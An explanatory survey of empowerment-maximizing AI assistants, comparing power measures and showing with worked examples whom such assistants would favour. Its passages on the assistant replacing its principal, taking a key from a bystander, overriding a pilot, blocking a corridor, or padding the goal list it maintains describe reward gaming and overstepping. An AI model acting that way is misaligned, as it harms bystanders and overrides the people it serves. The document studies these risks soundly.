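# Which humans an AI favors when it is built to maximize human empowerment

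## Empowerment as a goal for an AI assistant

In research on AI and robotics, empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. A person has a lot of it when they can reach many different situations and choose reliably among them, so a prisoner in a cell has very little. Several research groups have proposed empowerment as a goal for AI assistants. Such an assistant acts so that a person can bring about more things, rather than working out what the person wants and fetching it.

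An assistant rewarded for a person's power might earn more reward when control passes to someone who moves faster, knows more, owns better tools or is easier to help. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which reports on empowering assistants trained in simulated kitchens, lists "whom" to empower among the safety questions its method leaves open. The paper assumes a single human. It also notes that a designer could easily aim the method at one chosen individual, and urges care over that choice because societies have distributed power so unequally in the past.

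### Why designers avoid guessing goals

In the rival method, goal inference, the assistant watches what a person does, estimates their goal and helps with it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can fail, using the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D. A person is heading for door C, but the robot infers door B and opens that one instead, so the person cannot get through C. A second robot computes which doors, if opened, would give the person somewhere new to go, without estimating their destination. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so the robot opens only B and C, and the person walks through C.

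Du and colleagues say such errors can arise when the assistant's model of human behavior is wrong or when the true goal is missing from the goals the assistant considers. A wrong guess can also keep the assistant from getting the evidence that would correct it. In their grid simulations, a mistaken assistant sometimes moved a heavy block onto the goal, and the simulated person then stood beside the block, giving no further clue.

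Even a careful observer would have trouble inferring people's goals, because people make choices that do not serve those goals, sometimes do not know what they want, and change their minds. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite earlier work for the stronger claim that human goals are non-identifiable. Several goals can fit the same behavior, and when they do, more observation will not tell them apart.

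In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20% of the time, and they did so more often when the two patients were hard to rank. Predictive models fitted to the least stable participants had error rates 5 to 16% higher than models of the stable ones. The results show that the choices an assistant would learn from are inconsistent even over days. They do not measure how fast a person's own goals drift, because these were moral judgments about strangers and some of the switching was probably due to fatigue or inattention. Goals themselves may also change over months, and *Long-term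 Measurements* (2026) argues that changes in people's lives and personalities undermine training methods that assume fixed preferences.

Programmers who use AI coding assistants already face a mild form of the problem. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests a large block of code, which the programmer accepts and then spends time repairing because part of it rested on a wrong assumption. The assistant could ask first, but frequent questions interrupt the work.

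Du and colleagues did find that goal inference works better than empowerment when the list of possible goals is short and contains the right one. Empowerment also has a weakness of its own, because people sometimes choose to have fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and gives up many possible vacations. An assistant that only protected the family's options could work against that decision.

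A designer who uses empowerment still has to model people. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that the robot must identify the human in its surroundings and know what that human can do and perceive. The designer needs a model of what the person can do instead of a model of what the person wants. In the door example, door A is worthless because this person does not fit through it, but the same calculation would lead the robot to open it for a smaller person.

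### What the measure counts

The definition of empowerment comes from *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005). The paper treats the world as a communication channel whose input is an agent's actions and whose output is what the agent senses some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information about the actions that could show up in what the agent later senses.

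In the notation of Du and colleagues, who use the later state of the world in place of a sensor reading, the empowerment of a person in situation *s* is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), with I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

Here A is a sequence of actions, whose length the designer chooses, and S′ is the state at the end of it. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first H is the uncertainty about the final state before the person's actions are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. Their difference, I, is the mutual information between actions and outcome. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the possible action sequences.

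Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors, each of which reliably leads to a different room. If the person picks each door with probability one quarter, the uncertainty about the final room is log₂ 4 = 2 bits before the choice is known and zero afterward. The mutual information is therefore 2 − 0 = 2 bits. No other probabilities give a higher value, because the uncertainty over four outcomes is at most 2 bits, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. If the person is instead locked in a single room, every action ends in the same place. There is then no uncertainty about the final room, even before the choice is known, and the person's empowerment is zero.

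Having many possible outcomes does not by itself give a person empowerment. If a person has four buttons that each open one of the four doors at random, all four rooms are still possible, but knowing which button the person pressed does not help to predict the room, so empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. The same calculation applies to Du's robot if staying put counts as an outcome. The person has 0 bits with every door shut, 1 bit with only B open (two outcomes), and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, with B and C open (three outcomes). Opening A and D as well leaves the figure at 1.58 bits.

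The formula uses probabilities to score the situation, not to predict what the person will do. A person in the four-door hall who always walks through the same door still has 2 bits of empowerment. Some later work drops the maximum and instead scores the person's actual or assumed behavior, which is called effective empowerment.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment can be calculated by counting. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version of empowerment that considers the whole path, not only its end. In this version, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of paths an observer could tell apart. Heitzig and Potham's measure is based on goals instead of information, but it also gives log₂ *k* bits to a person who is certain to achieve whichever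 of *k* goals they choose.

Because the measure is logarithmic, who benefits depends on whether the assistant adds options or multiplies them. A second option is worth one bit to someone who had only one, while a fifth is worth about 0.32 bits to someone who had four. If the assistant can add only one option for whomever it helps, the measure favors helping the person with the fewest. But doubling anyone's options is worth one bit, so the assistant gets as much credit for taking a capable person from a thousand options to two thousand as for taking someone in a locked room from one option to two.

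### From an agent's own power to another person's

Klyubin and colleagues were looking for one drive that could stand in for many, such as a bacterium's pursuit of sugar, a chimpanzee's pursuit of status, and a person's pursuit of money. They argued that each of these brings more options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where players improved once they began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. An agent that follows this drive increases its own power, and Klyubin and colleagues did not have assistants in mind.

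Salge and Polani put a human's actions and perceptions into the empowerment formula and let a robot choose movements that raise the human's score. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but cannot harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. The score is low when the robot stands right beside the person, because it gets in the way. When the person is too far from the laser to reach it, blocking the beam does not raise the score, so the robot has no incentive to block it.

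With Du and colleagues the idea reached assistants that learn by trial and error, and they tested it with human players of a simulated landing game. They added the human's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human,

where *c* sets how heavily empowerment counts. The extra term contains no description of the human. The designer decides whose power it refers to by choosing whose position and possible movements go into the calculation.

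Ellis and colleagues have since applied the approach to language models that write code. Their assistant learns to complete only the text that another model can easily predict, and to stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time, although it made 38% fewer suggestions. This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful without a model of the user's goal. The study doesn't test favoritism, since each session had one assistant and one programmer.

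Questions about favoritism involve more than one person. The *assistant* is the AI system, and the *principal* is the person or group it is built to empower. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call the principal the "user" and add a *bystander*, someone whom the assistant's actions affect but whose power is not part of its objective. They measure a bystander's loss of power against a *reference policy*, a baseline way for the assistant to behave, such as acting at random. The bystander's disempowerment is their empowerment under the reference policy minus their empowerment under the assistant's learned behavior.

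The choice of baseline can determine whether someone counts as losing empowerment. Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, sit in separate locked rooms, and a single key fits both doors. Neither can pass the key to the other, but the assistant can carry it. With the key, Ann could stay or reach three other rooms, so she would have four possible outcomes, or 2 bits of empowerment. Ben's door opens onto a longer corridor, so the key would give him eight outcomes, or 3 bits. Whoever lacks the key has 0 bits. Ann is the principal, and the assistant brings her the key. Ben has lost 3 bits if the reference policy used as the baseline would have left the key with him, but he has lost nothing if it would have left the key in a drawer that neither can reach.

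### Three ways of favoring someone

An assistant could favor Ben over Ann, or Ann over Ben, in ways that are easy to run together.

An assistant that maximizes its principal's empowerment could raise its score by replacing the principal, if the objective refers to whoever holds that position and the assistant has some influence over who does. The score is 2 bits when Ann holds the position and the key, and 3 bits when Ben holds both, so the assistant gains 1 bit by getting Ben into Ann's place. If the objective refers to Ann herself, the move gains nothing. This follows from the formula, but the experiments of Du and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues do not test it, because the assistant had no say in who its principal was.

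An assistant built to maximize its principal's empowerment could help the principal at other people's expense. Suppose Ann is the principal and Ben has a key, which the assistant takes from him and gives to her. Ann gains 2 bits of empowerment and Ben loses 3, but the objective counts only Ann's gain, so the assistant can harm Ben without any hostility toward him. Yang and colleagues found bystander losses in 27 to 96% of their randomly generated grid environments, depending on the conditions.

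It could also help some members of a group it serves more than others. If Ann and Ben are both principals and the objective adds up their bits, the assistant gives Ben the key, because 3 bits is more than 2. Ann stays locked in because her corridor is shorter, even though the objective counts them both and nobody has lost a position. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives extra weight to people with little power, but they still list a redistribution of power between humans among its possible effects.

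Fixing one of these problems can leave another in place or even cause it. If the objective names Ann, the assistant is no longer rewarded for replacing her, but this does nothing for Ben. Adding Ben's power to the objective makes his losses count, but the assistant must then divide its help between them, and if the objective is a plain sum, it will favor whichever person's power it can increase by more bits. Which people the assistant favors therefore depends on a sequence of design choices: how to measure one person's power, how to model that person's abilities, how to define the person served, how to treat everyone else, how to combine several people, and whom to count.

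## Choosing a measure of one person's power

An assistant built to increase a person's power needs a numerical measure of that power. Channel capacity, the original definition, is hard to calculate outside small simulations, so most working assistants use a substitute. The substitutes measure somewhat different things, so which of two people scores as more powerful can depend on the substitute used.

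### Channel capacity

To calculate E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), the assistant must know which actions the person can take and how likely each sequence of actions is to produce each later state. In a small world, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then finds the maximum. Du and colleagues note that the algorithm becomes impractical when there are many states or actions, or when the assistant looks far ahead. With six possible actions, there are about 60 million sequences of ten.

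Channel capacity falls sharply when actions are unreliable. Suppose a person can choose between two doors, and each choice works nine times in ten but otherwise sends them through the other door. The uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit before the choice is known and 0.47 bits afterward, which leaves 0.53 bits of empowerment, so a 10% failure rate removes almost half of the score.

The original definition fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so it doesn't count the ability to change plans in response to new observations. It also doesn't include goals, so a room nobody would want to enter counts as much as the exit. Because it takes the maximum, it scores a situation as if the person would make perfect use of it. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant maximizing this score would offer people as many options as possible, even when they can't cope with so many.

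### The spread of final states

Du and colleagues needed a score fast enough to use while a human was playing. In a simulated grid, they sampled 1,000 sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different final states. Counting doesn't work in a game with continuous motion, because two final positions almost never match exactly. For that game, they simulated a few random sequences of actions and used the variance of the final states, which measures how spread out they are.

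Variance takes little computation, but it isn't measured in bits and can rank situations differently from channel capacity. Suppose a person is equally likely to end up in any available room. Two rooms 10 meters apart have a variance of 25, while four rooms in a row, each 1 meter from the next, have a variance of only 1.25, although they offer 2 bits of choice instead of 1. Because variance grows with the square of distance, someone who can travel twice as far to the same number of places gets four times the score. The method also assumes that random disturbances are small and equally strong everywhere. Otherwise, places where things happen by chance would score as if the person controlled what happens there.

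In the grid experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know the person's goal. The table gives the results for trials in which the person started in the center with a block on each side.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps, successful trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
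| Goal inference, two possible goals, true one included | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, true one missing | 55% | 3.30 |
| Empowerment, from counting final states | 100% | 4.80 |
| Empowerment, from variance | 100% | 6.71 |

Empowerment was reliable but took more steps than goal inference. Some of that difference arises because the step counts leave out failed trials, so the figure of 2.27 covers only the half of the trials in which goal inference worked. When the person started in a corner, the success rates were closer, at 90% for goal inference over every square and 100% for empowerment. The variance version's cruder estimate occasionally led the assistant to block the goal, so that version succeeded 99% of the time there.

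The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. The assistant shared the controls and received the player's last 20 inputs, but it could not see the flags. Its reward combined successful landing with a small bonus for the variance of the lander's possible positions. Du and colleagues first tested it with four deliberately flawed computer pilots. The figures are percentages of successful landings.

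| Simulated pilot | Alone | Assistant without empowerment bonus | Assistant with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy: takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Sensor: steers sideways but never fires the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Noop: does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy: repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |

The bonus benefited the pilots unequally. Each game had only one pilot, so the assistant was not choosing between people. The benefit did not simply follow skill either. Noisy and Laggy were about equally good alone, but the bonus added 22 points for Noisy and took away about one for Laggy. Noop's improvement cannot have come from greater control, since Noop never acts. The person and the assistant fly the same craft, so a score for where the craft can go partly measures the assistant's own power.

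Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each version of the assistant, without knowing how the two differed. Their average success rate was 17% without the bonus and 33% with it. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the assistant made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher too (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest that the effect on control was mixed, because the assistant kept the lander steadier but left them less command of the sideways thrusters.

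### Goals that use up options

When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and kept the lander hovering. The pilot's goal was to land, but landing had a low empowerment score because a lander on the ground can reach fewer places than one in the air.

A person who wants something at the end of a narrow tunnel must give up options to get it, as a family does when it decides to have a child. Each step into the tunnel reduces the number of places the person can quickly reach, so an assistant that maximizes this number has a reason to keep them out.

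Du and colleagues accept this limit and propose combining empowerment with goal inference. Their lander already used the ordinary reward for landing, plus an empowerment bonus with a weight of only 0.001. The study is therefore evidence for adding empowerment to a task reward, but not for an assistant that pursues empowerment alone.

### Counting the states a person can reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn just by watching. Channel capacity requires a simulator in which to try out the person's actions. They replaced it with three measures of "choice":

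- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the person might be in after *n* steps.
- *Entropic choice* is H(S′ | s), the uncertainty about which of those states it will be.
- *Immediate choice* is the uncertainty about the person's very next action, and it requires only a prediction of that action.

Entropic choice is the mutual information formula without the subtracted term, H(S′ | A, s). If each action has only one possible result, that term is zero and the two are equal. If results are partly random, entropic choice counts the randomness as power. The person with four buttons that open doors at random has zero empowerment but 2 bits of entropic choice. Immediate choice, oddly, gives a higher score to someone who dithers between four directions than to someone who knows where to go.

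Franzmeyer and colleagues removed one source of error by calculating the person's choice with the assistant's own actions taken as given. The state of the world includes the assistant's position, so the assistant could otherwise raise the entropy by moving unpredictably, without giving the person any more choice.

Their first tests used a grid with a simulated "leader" in place of a person. In one layout, the assistant had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader. In another, the leader's target was at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the assistant only had to stay out of the way. Assistants that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future did both. But with a horizon of one step and a high weight on the future, the tunnel problem appeared, and the assistant blocked the corridor's entrance because the corridor offered the leader few choices.

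Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the published code of Du and colleagues with every horizon from 1 to 12 steps. The assistant opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only with horizons of 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 passed both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the score mixed the assistant's power with the leader's.

In larger simulations, the researchers used immediate choice, which is easier to compute. In a foraging game that required two players to collect each apple, an assistant using this measure did about as well as one that received the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants learned to intercept the leader's pursuers, and the pursuers caught the leader less often than when the assistants were trained on the leader's reward. The researchers attribute this to more frequent feedback, since the score for choice changes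 at every moment, while the leader's reward changes mainly when someone is caught.

In a further test, an assistant handed out three kinds of resource to two simulated consumers, each of whom disliked a different kind. When the assistant distributed resources at random, consumers lacked the resource they tried to use 34% of the time. The four versions that maximized choice reduced this to between 7 and 8%, about the same as an assistant trained directly on the failures. These figures are averages over both consumers, so they don't show whether one did better than the other.

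### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses effective empowerment, which keeps the subtraction that entropic choice leaves out and scores the person's actual behavior:

E_eff = expected sum over time of γᵗ · I(aₜ ; S⁺ | sₜ).

Here aₜ is the person's action at time *t*, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the calculation extends and how much the assistant values later moments. The assistant needs to see the situation and the person's actions, but doesn't need a simulator or a list of goals.

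It would still be difficult to estimate the probability of every possible future directly. The method, called ESR, avoids this by learning to compare futures:

1. The assistant and the person act together, and the program records the situations, both players' actions and what happened later.
2. Neural networks turn these records into lists of numbers. One list, φ, represents the current situation with both players' actions. Another, φ′, leaves out the person's action. A third, ψ, represents a later state.
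3. Training shows the networks the true later state for each moment, along with later states taken from other moments. It adjusts the lists so that φ and φ′ each match the true ψ closely and the others poorly. This is *contrastive* learning.
4. The match between φ and ψ then estimates, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier that later state has become given everything known at the time. The match between φ′ and ψ gives the same estimate without the person's action. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the contribution of the person's action, plus a constant that does not affect which behavior is best.
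5. The assistant receives this difference as its reward, adjusts its behavior, and the cycle repeats.

In the four-door hall, a person who uses each door equally often has 2 bits of effective empowerment, the same as their channel capacity. A person who always takes the same door has 0 bits, because an observer learns nothing new from their action. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment therefore has little reason to open doors a person never uses. This saves effort, but the measure could make someone with fixed habits look powerless.

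The result also depends on what behavior the calculation assumes. Yang and colleagues, who measure effective empowerment, say that a person in a locked room has more of it with a key than without one, even if they choose to stay. That is true if the calculation assumes the person sometimes uses the key, for example by moving at random, but the key adds nothing if the calculation uses the habits of someone who never leaves.

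There is a mathematical argument that effective empowerment serves people's goals. If γ is close enough to 1, then

√E_eff ≤ (β / e) · J,

where J is the reward that the person obtains on average over possible goals, β measures how reliably they choose better actions, and *e* is about 2.718. High effective empowerment thus guarantees some minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person could have any goal, with rewards spread evenly over all states, and that every state remains reachable. Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on a similar argument, citing a theorem that for most possible goals the best plan keeps more options open. Both arguments are about averages over goals, so neither protects the particular person who wants to go into the tunnel.

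The experiments compared ESR with the method of Du and colleagues. In a grid with two blocks, both eventually did equally well, although ESR learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant moving at random. The researchers then used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. A program trained to imitate a player took the place of the human. The table gives the average score in each kitchen.

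| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR came first in all three, but random movement did surprisingly well and beat both rival methods in Cramped Room. In one recorded game, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the person's lead but lost some time by doing so. No real people took part in these tests.

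### Language models that stop at decisions

Ellis and colleagues based their coding assistant on effective empowerment, and they knew of no earlier work that had trained language models this way. To decide where the assistant should stop, they picked a random point in an existing program and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. They took the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold, then trained the assistant to write only that stretch.

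The connection with empowerment is looser than in ESR. A person's next piece of text cannot carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about that text, so predictable text must carry little. But an unpredictable word might be either an important decision or an arbitrary variable name that affects nothing. The method finds places where a programmer could have a lot of influence, but does not check whether they do.

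Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models as assistants on 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by another model. They tested the assistants on 554 new problems, with two larger models acting as the programmer. As with the lander pilots, the benefit depended on who received the help. With Gemma 3 as the programmer, the share of problems solved rose to 17–18%, from 7–10% under the best alternative. With Llama 3.3, the gains were less even. One assistant raised the share from 17.0 to 28.2%, while another raised it only from 19.8 to 21.8%, a difference about the size of the statistical error.

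In the study with 18 human programmers, the empowering assistant made shorter suggestions, averaging 44 characters against 82 for the baseline. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the baseline's, and later deleted less of the accepted text. These figures, like people's preference for the assistant, are evidence that it was less intrusive, but not that people solved more problems.

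Researchers also use the measure to assess AI agents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) treats an agent's effective empowerment as an indicator of its capability, and Ellis and colleagues report that the study found a high correlation between empowerment and success at tasks. If the same holds for people, a capable person will tend to score higher than a less capable one in the same situation.

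### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham object that a purely informational measure has no clear connection with getting what one wants. Their alternative starts with a large set of possible goals, each defined as the set of states in which it would be fulfilled. For each goal *g*, the assistant calculates C, the person's discounted chance of reaching it:

- C_g(s) = 1 if the goal is already fulfilled in state *s*;
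- otherwise C_g(s) = γ · (the expected value of C_g in the next state), or 0 if nothing further can happen.

With γ = 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has C = 0.9³, or about 0.73. The person's power is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is a number greater than 1.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from conditions they think a measure of power should satisfy. An unreachable goal should add nothing. If a person faces two unrelated situations, their total power should be the sum of their power in each, which leads to the logarithm. The exponent ζ comes from a preference for reliability. Raising the probability of a likely goal should count for more than raising the probability of an unlikely goal by the same amount. For example, if ζ were 1, a set of two certain goals and a set of four goals that each have a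 50% chance would both be worth 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the value they recommend, the two certain goals are still worth 1 bit, but the four uncertain ones are worth log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

Unlike channel capacity, this measure accounts for human error, because C depends on a model of how the person would pursue each goal. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the assistant cannot undo its actions. An assistant maximizing channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation. Under this measure, in an example with γ = 0.99, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the assistant should ask once and then obey. Asking guards against mistakes, but the goal would be unattainable if the assistant never obeyed.

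The result partly addresses the tunnel problem, because the ability to make an irreversible choice counts as power before the person makes it. Their score falls afterward. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant could also learn which goals are likely and give them more weight in the sum, which would move the method partway back toward goal inference.

The designer must supply the set of goals and the model of behavior, and could get either wrong. If the designer lists "a meal" as one goal for Ann but twenty separate dishes for Ben, Ben gets over 4 bits for access to the same kitchen and Ann gets none. Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen level of detail could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models. Their paper contains proofs and worked examples but no experiments. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which develops related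 measures, includes a learning experiment in a grid and says that tests with real people are still needed.

### One key, different winners

The choice of measure can decide who gets help. Take Ann and Ben in their locked rooms again, where the single key would give Ann four possible outcomes or Ben eight. Suppose Ben's doors are faulty, so he gets the outcome he aims for half the time and otherwise gets one of the other seven at random. The table shows what the key is worth to each of them, with every outcome treated as one goal and no discounting. Both choose evenly among their options except where noted.

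| Measure | Ann | Ben | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable states, as a logarithm | 2 bits | 3 bits | Ben |
| Entropy of reachable states | 2 bits | 3 bits | Ben |
| Channel capacity | 2 bits | 0.60 bits | Ann |
| Effective empowerment | 2 bits | 0.60 bits | Ann |
| Effective empowerment, if Ann always stays in her room | 0 bits | 0.60 bits | Ben |
| Goal-attainment power with ζ = 2 | 2 bits | 1 bit | Ann |

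These figures follow from the formulas, and no experiment has tested such a case. Ben scores higher on measures that count possible outcomes, because he has more of them, though he has little control over which one occurs. Ann does better on measures that require control, unless the assistant judges her by her habits and she usually stays at home.

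## How a person's abilities change the score

Ann and Ben had different doors. Two people with the same doors can also differ in ability, because one chooses more reliably or can turn a handle the other can't. Whether that difference affects the score depends on the measure.

### Actions and skill

Channel capacity depends on which actions a person can perform. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give its upper limit over *T* steps as *T* times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions available at each step. Over three steps, the limit is 9 bits for someone who can press eight buttons and 3 bits for someone who can press only two.

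How well a person uses the buttons doesn't affect their score, because capacity is calculated as if they used them perfectly. If 54 buttons each lead to a different outcome, anyone who can press them all scores log₂ 54, or 5.75 bits, even if they usually press the wrong one.

The designer has to decide what counts as the person's action and what counts as its result. Suppose someone with a tremor chooses between two doors and goes through the wrong one 10% of the time. If the model treats the tremor as an unreliable link between action and result, capacity is 0.53 bits. If it treats the slip as part of how the person chooses, capacity is the full 1 bit. Goal-attainment power with ζ = 2 is log₂(2 × 0.9²), about 0.70 bits, in both cases, because it depends only on how often the person gets through the door they wanted.

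Effective empowerment depends on the person's behavior, so skill can change it, but more skill does not always raise it. Suppose someone always wants the same item from a menu of six. If they pick it 92% of the time and otherwise pick one of the rest at random, their effective empowerment is 0.61 bits. If they pick it only 60% of the time, it is 1.91 bits. The less reliable person scores higher because their choices are harder to predict, so each one carries more information about the outcome.

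Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split this information into two parts. One reveals which goal the person was pursuing, and the other comes from variation that the goal does not explain, such as noise or exploration. If both people are equally likely to want any of the six items, each has a total of 2.58 bits, but 1.97 of those bits reveal the goal for the reliable person, compared with 0.67 for the other. An assistant that maximizes the total has no reason to prefer one part to the other. The correlation between empowerment and success in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* is therefore a finding about the agents and tasks in that paper, and does not follow from the definition of empowerment.

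### A menu of six items or 54

Goal-attainment power rises with skill when the situation stays the same. Heitzig and Potham work through a case in which the assistant decides how many items, *k*, to put on a menu, and each item fulfills a different goal. They model the person with a rationality parameter, β. The person is e^β times as likely to choose the item they want as any particular wrong item, or about 7 times when β = 2 and 55 times when β = 4. When β = 0, the person chooses at random.

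The chance of getting the wanted item is then e^β / (e^β + k − 1). With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, the person's power is

I = log₂ k + 2 log₂(e^β / (e^β + k − 1)).

The first term counts the options. The second is a penalty for mistakes, which grows with the number of options because there are more wrong ones to pick. The table compares Carla (β = 2) with Dan (β = 4).

| Items on the menu | Carla gets what she wants | Carla's power | Dan gets what he wants | Dan's power |
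|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.6 bits | 98% | 0.9 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.1 bits | 92% | 2.3 bits |
| 54 | 12% | −0.3 bits | 51% | 3.8 bits |

With 54 items, Carla's score is negative, which is lower than she would score with no choice at all. Heitzig and Potham intended some scores to be negative. They chose ζ = 2 partly so that a person with no influence over which of *k* equally likely outcomes occurs would score as far below zero as a person with full control scores above it. Someone choosing at random from the 54 items would therefore score −5.75 bits, and Carla still scores much higher than that.

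The best length for a menu is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, which gives six for Carla and 54 for Dan. Heitzig and Potham present this limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but Dan would still choose the wrong item almost half the time, as would any reliable chooser with a menu of the best length when ζ = 2. With ζ = 3, the menu would be about half as long, and Dan would choose correctly about two thirds of the time. The model is also crude because it assumes that every extra item adds the same risk of error. Headings or a search box would make a long menu easier to use than the formula implies.

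### A high score and a high gain

Dan never scores lower than Carla in the table, but that doesn't settle whom the assistant will help. An assistant that maximizes their combined power compares how much each would gain from its help. (The level of the score matters more when the assistant can influence who its principal is.)

Suppose Carla and Dan each start with one item, and the assistant can give a six-item menu to only one of them. Carla would gain 1.1 bits and Dan 2.3, so the assistant helps Dan. Now suppose Dan already has his 54 items, Carla still has one, and the assistant can add six items to one of their menus. Dan's power would fall very slightly, because 60 items are more than he handles well, while Carla would gain 1.1 bits. The assistant therefore helps Carla, although she is less capable than Dan and would still have less power than him afterward.

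Instead of adding items, the assistant could raise a person's β by making the menu easier to use, for example with clearer labels. Under the formula, the gain from a small rise in β is proportional to the person's chance of error, so people who make more mistakes gain more. On the six-item menu, raising β by 1 adds 0.85 bits for Carla but only 0.16 for Dan. The same increase in β may be harder to produce in one person than in another.

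When two people start with the same few options, the AI gives extra options to the more reliable person and helps the less reliable one choose. These results come from the formula, not an experiment, although the simulated pilots in Du and colleagues' landing game also benefited in ways their skill did not predict.

### How finely the designer lists goals

A finer list of goals raises a person's goal-attainment power, as in the example of the meal and the twenty dishes. Heitzig and Potham warn that this leaves room for manipulation and mistakes. Whether the person also gets more help depends on which goals the designer divides.

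Suppose Carla and Dan are both at home, and the assistant can drive only one of them into town, where either could reach every destination without fail. Carla's list has one goal at home and three in town, so the trip takes her from one reachable goal to four, a gain of 2 bits. On Dan's list, the designer has split the same three destinations into fifteen shops but left home as a single goal. The trip takes him from one reachable goal to sixteen, a gain of 4 bits, so the assistant drives Dan.

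If the designer also splits Dan's home into five rooms, Dan starts with five reachable goals and ends with twenty, so his gain is back to 2 bits. Listing all of his goals five times as finely adds 2.3 bits to his score everywhere but does not change his gain from help. The assistant shifts toward Dan when the list divides the things it can provide more finely than the things he already has. This holds for a plain sum of people's scores. In a total that gives more weight to people with little power, even uniform detail would matter, because it would make Dan look more powerful than he is.

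The lists could be unevenly detailed without anyone intending it. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive them from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, which would avoid collecting data on each individual. But the lists could then divide activities that people often write about more finely than activities they rarely describe.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* suggests a list of goals in which every possible course of events fulfills exactly one goal. This stops the designer from counting the same outcome twice, but leaves open how finely to divide the outcomes. Heitzig and Potham's later paper instead treats every state of the world as a possible goal, so nobody has to write a separate list, and the level of detail comes from the assistant's model of the world. The earlier paper had rejected single-state goals for complex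 settings, partly because the resulting list would work poorly when the designer refined that model.

Channel capacity can be calculated without a list of goals, but it counts every difference the person can make, however trivial. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four possible goals, seven switches and three time steps. The robot can let the person pursue the goals, or it can block the goals and let the person flip the switches, which have no effect on them. Capacity is 9 bits with the switches and about 3.7 bits with the goals. An assistant that used capacity to choose between two people would therefore let one flip useless switches rather than let the other pursue the goals.

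Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximizing goal-attainment power could exploit the choice of goals to raise its score. If the robot maintains the list of goals, adding goals for a person may be easier than helping them.

### Ability that varies with the situation

Carla and Dan each had a fixed β, but people choose better in some situations than in others. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, and they acknowledge in both of their papers that this gives the assistant an incentive to bring about situations in which β is higher.

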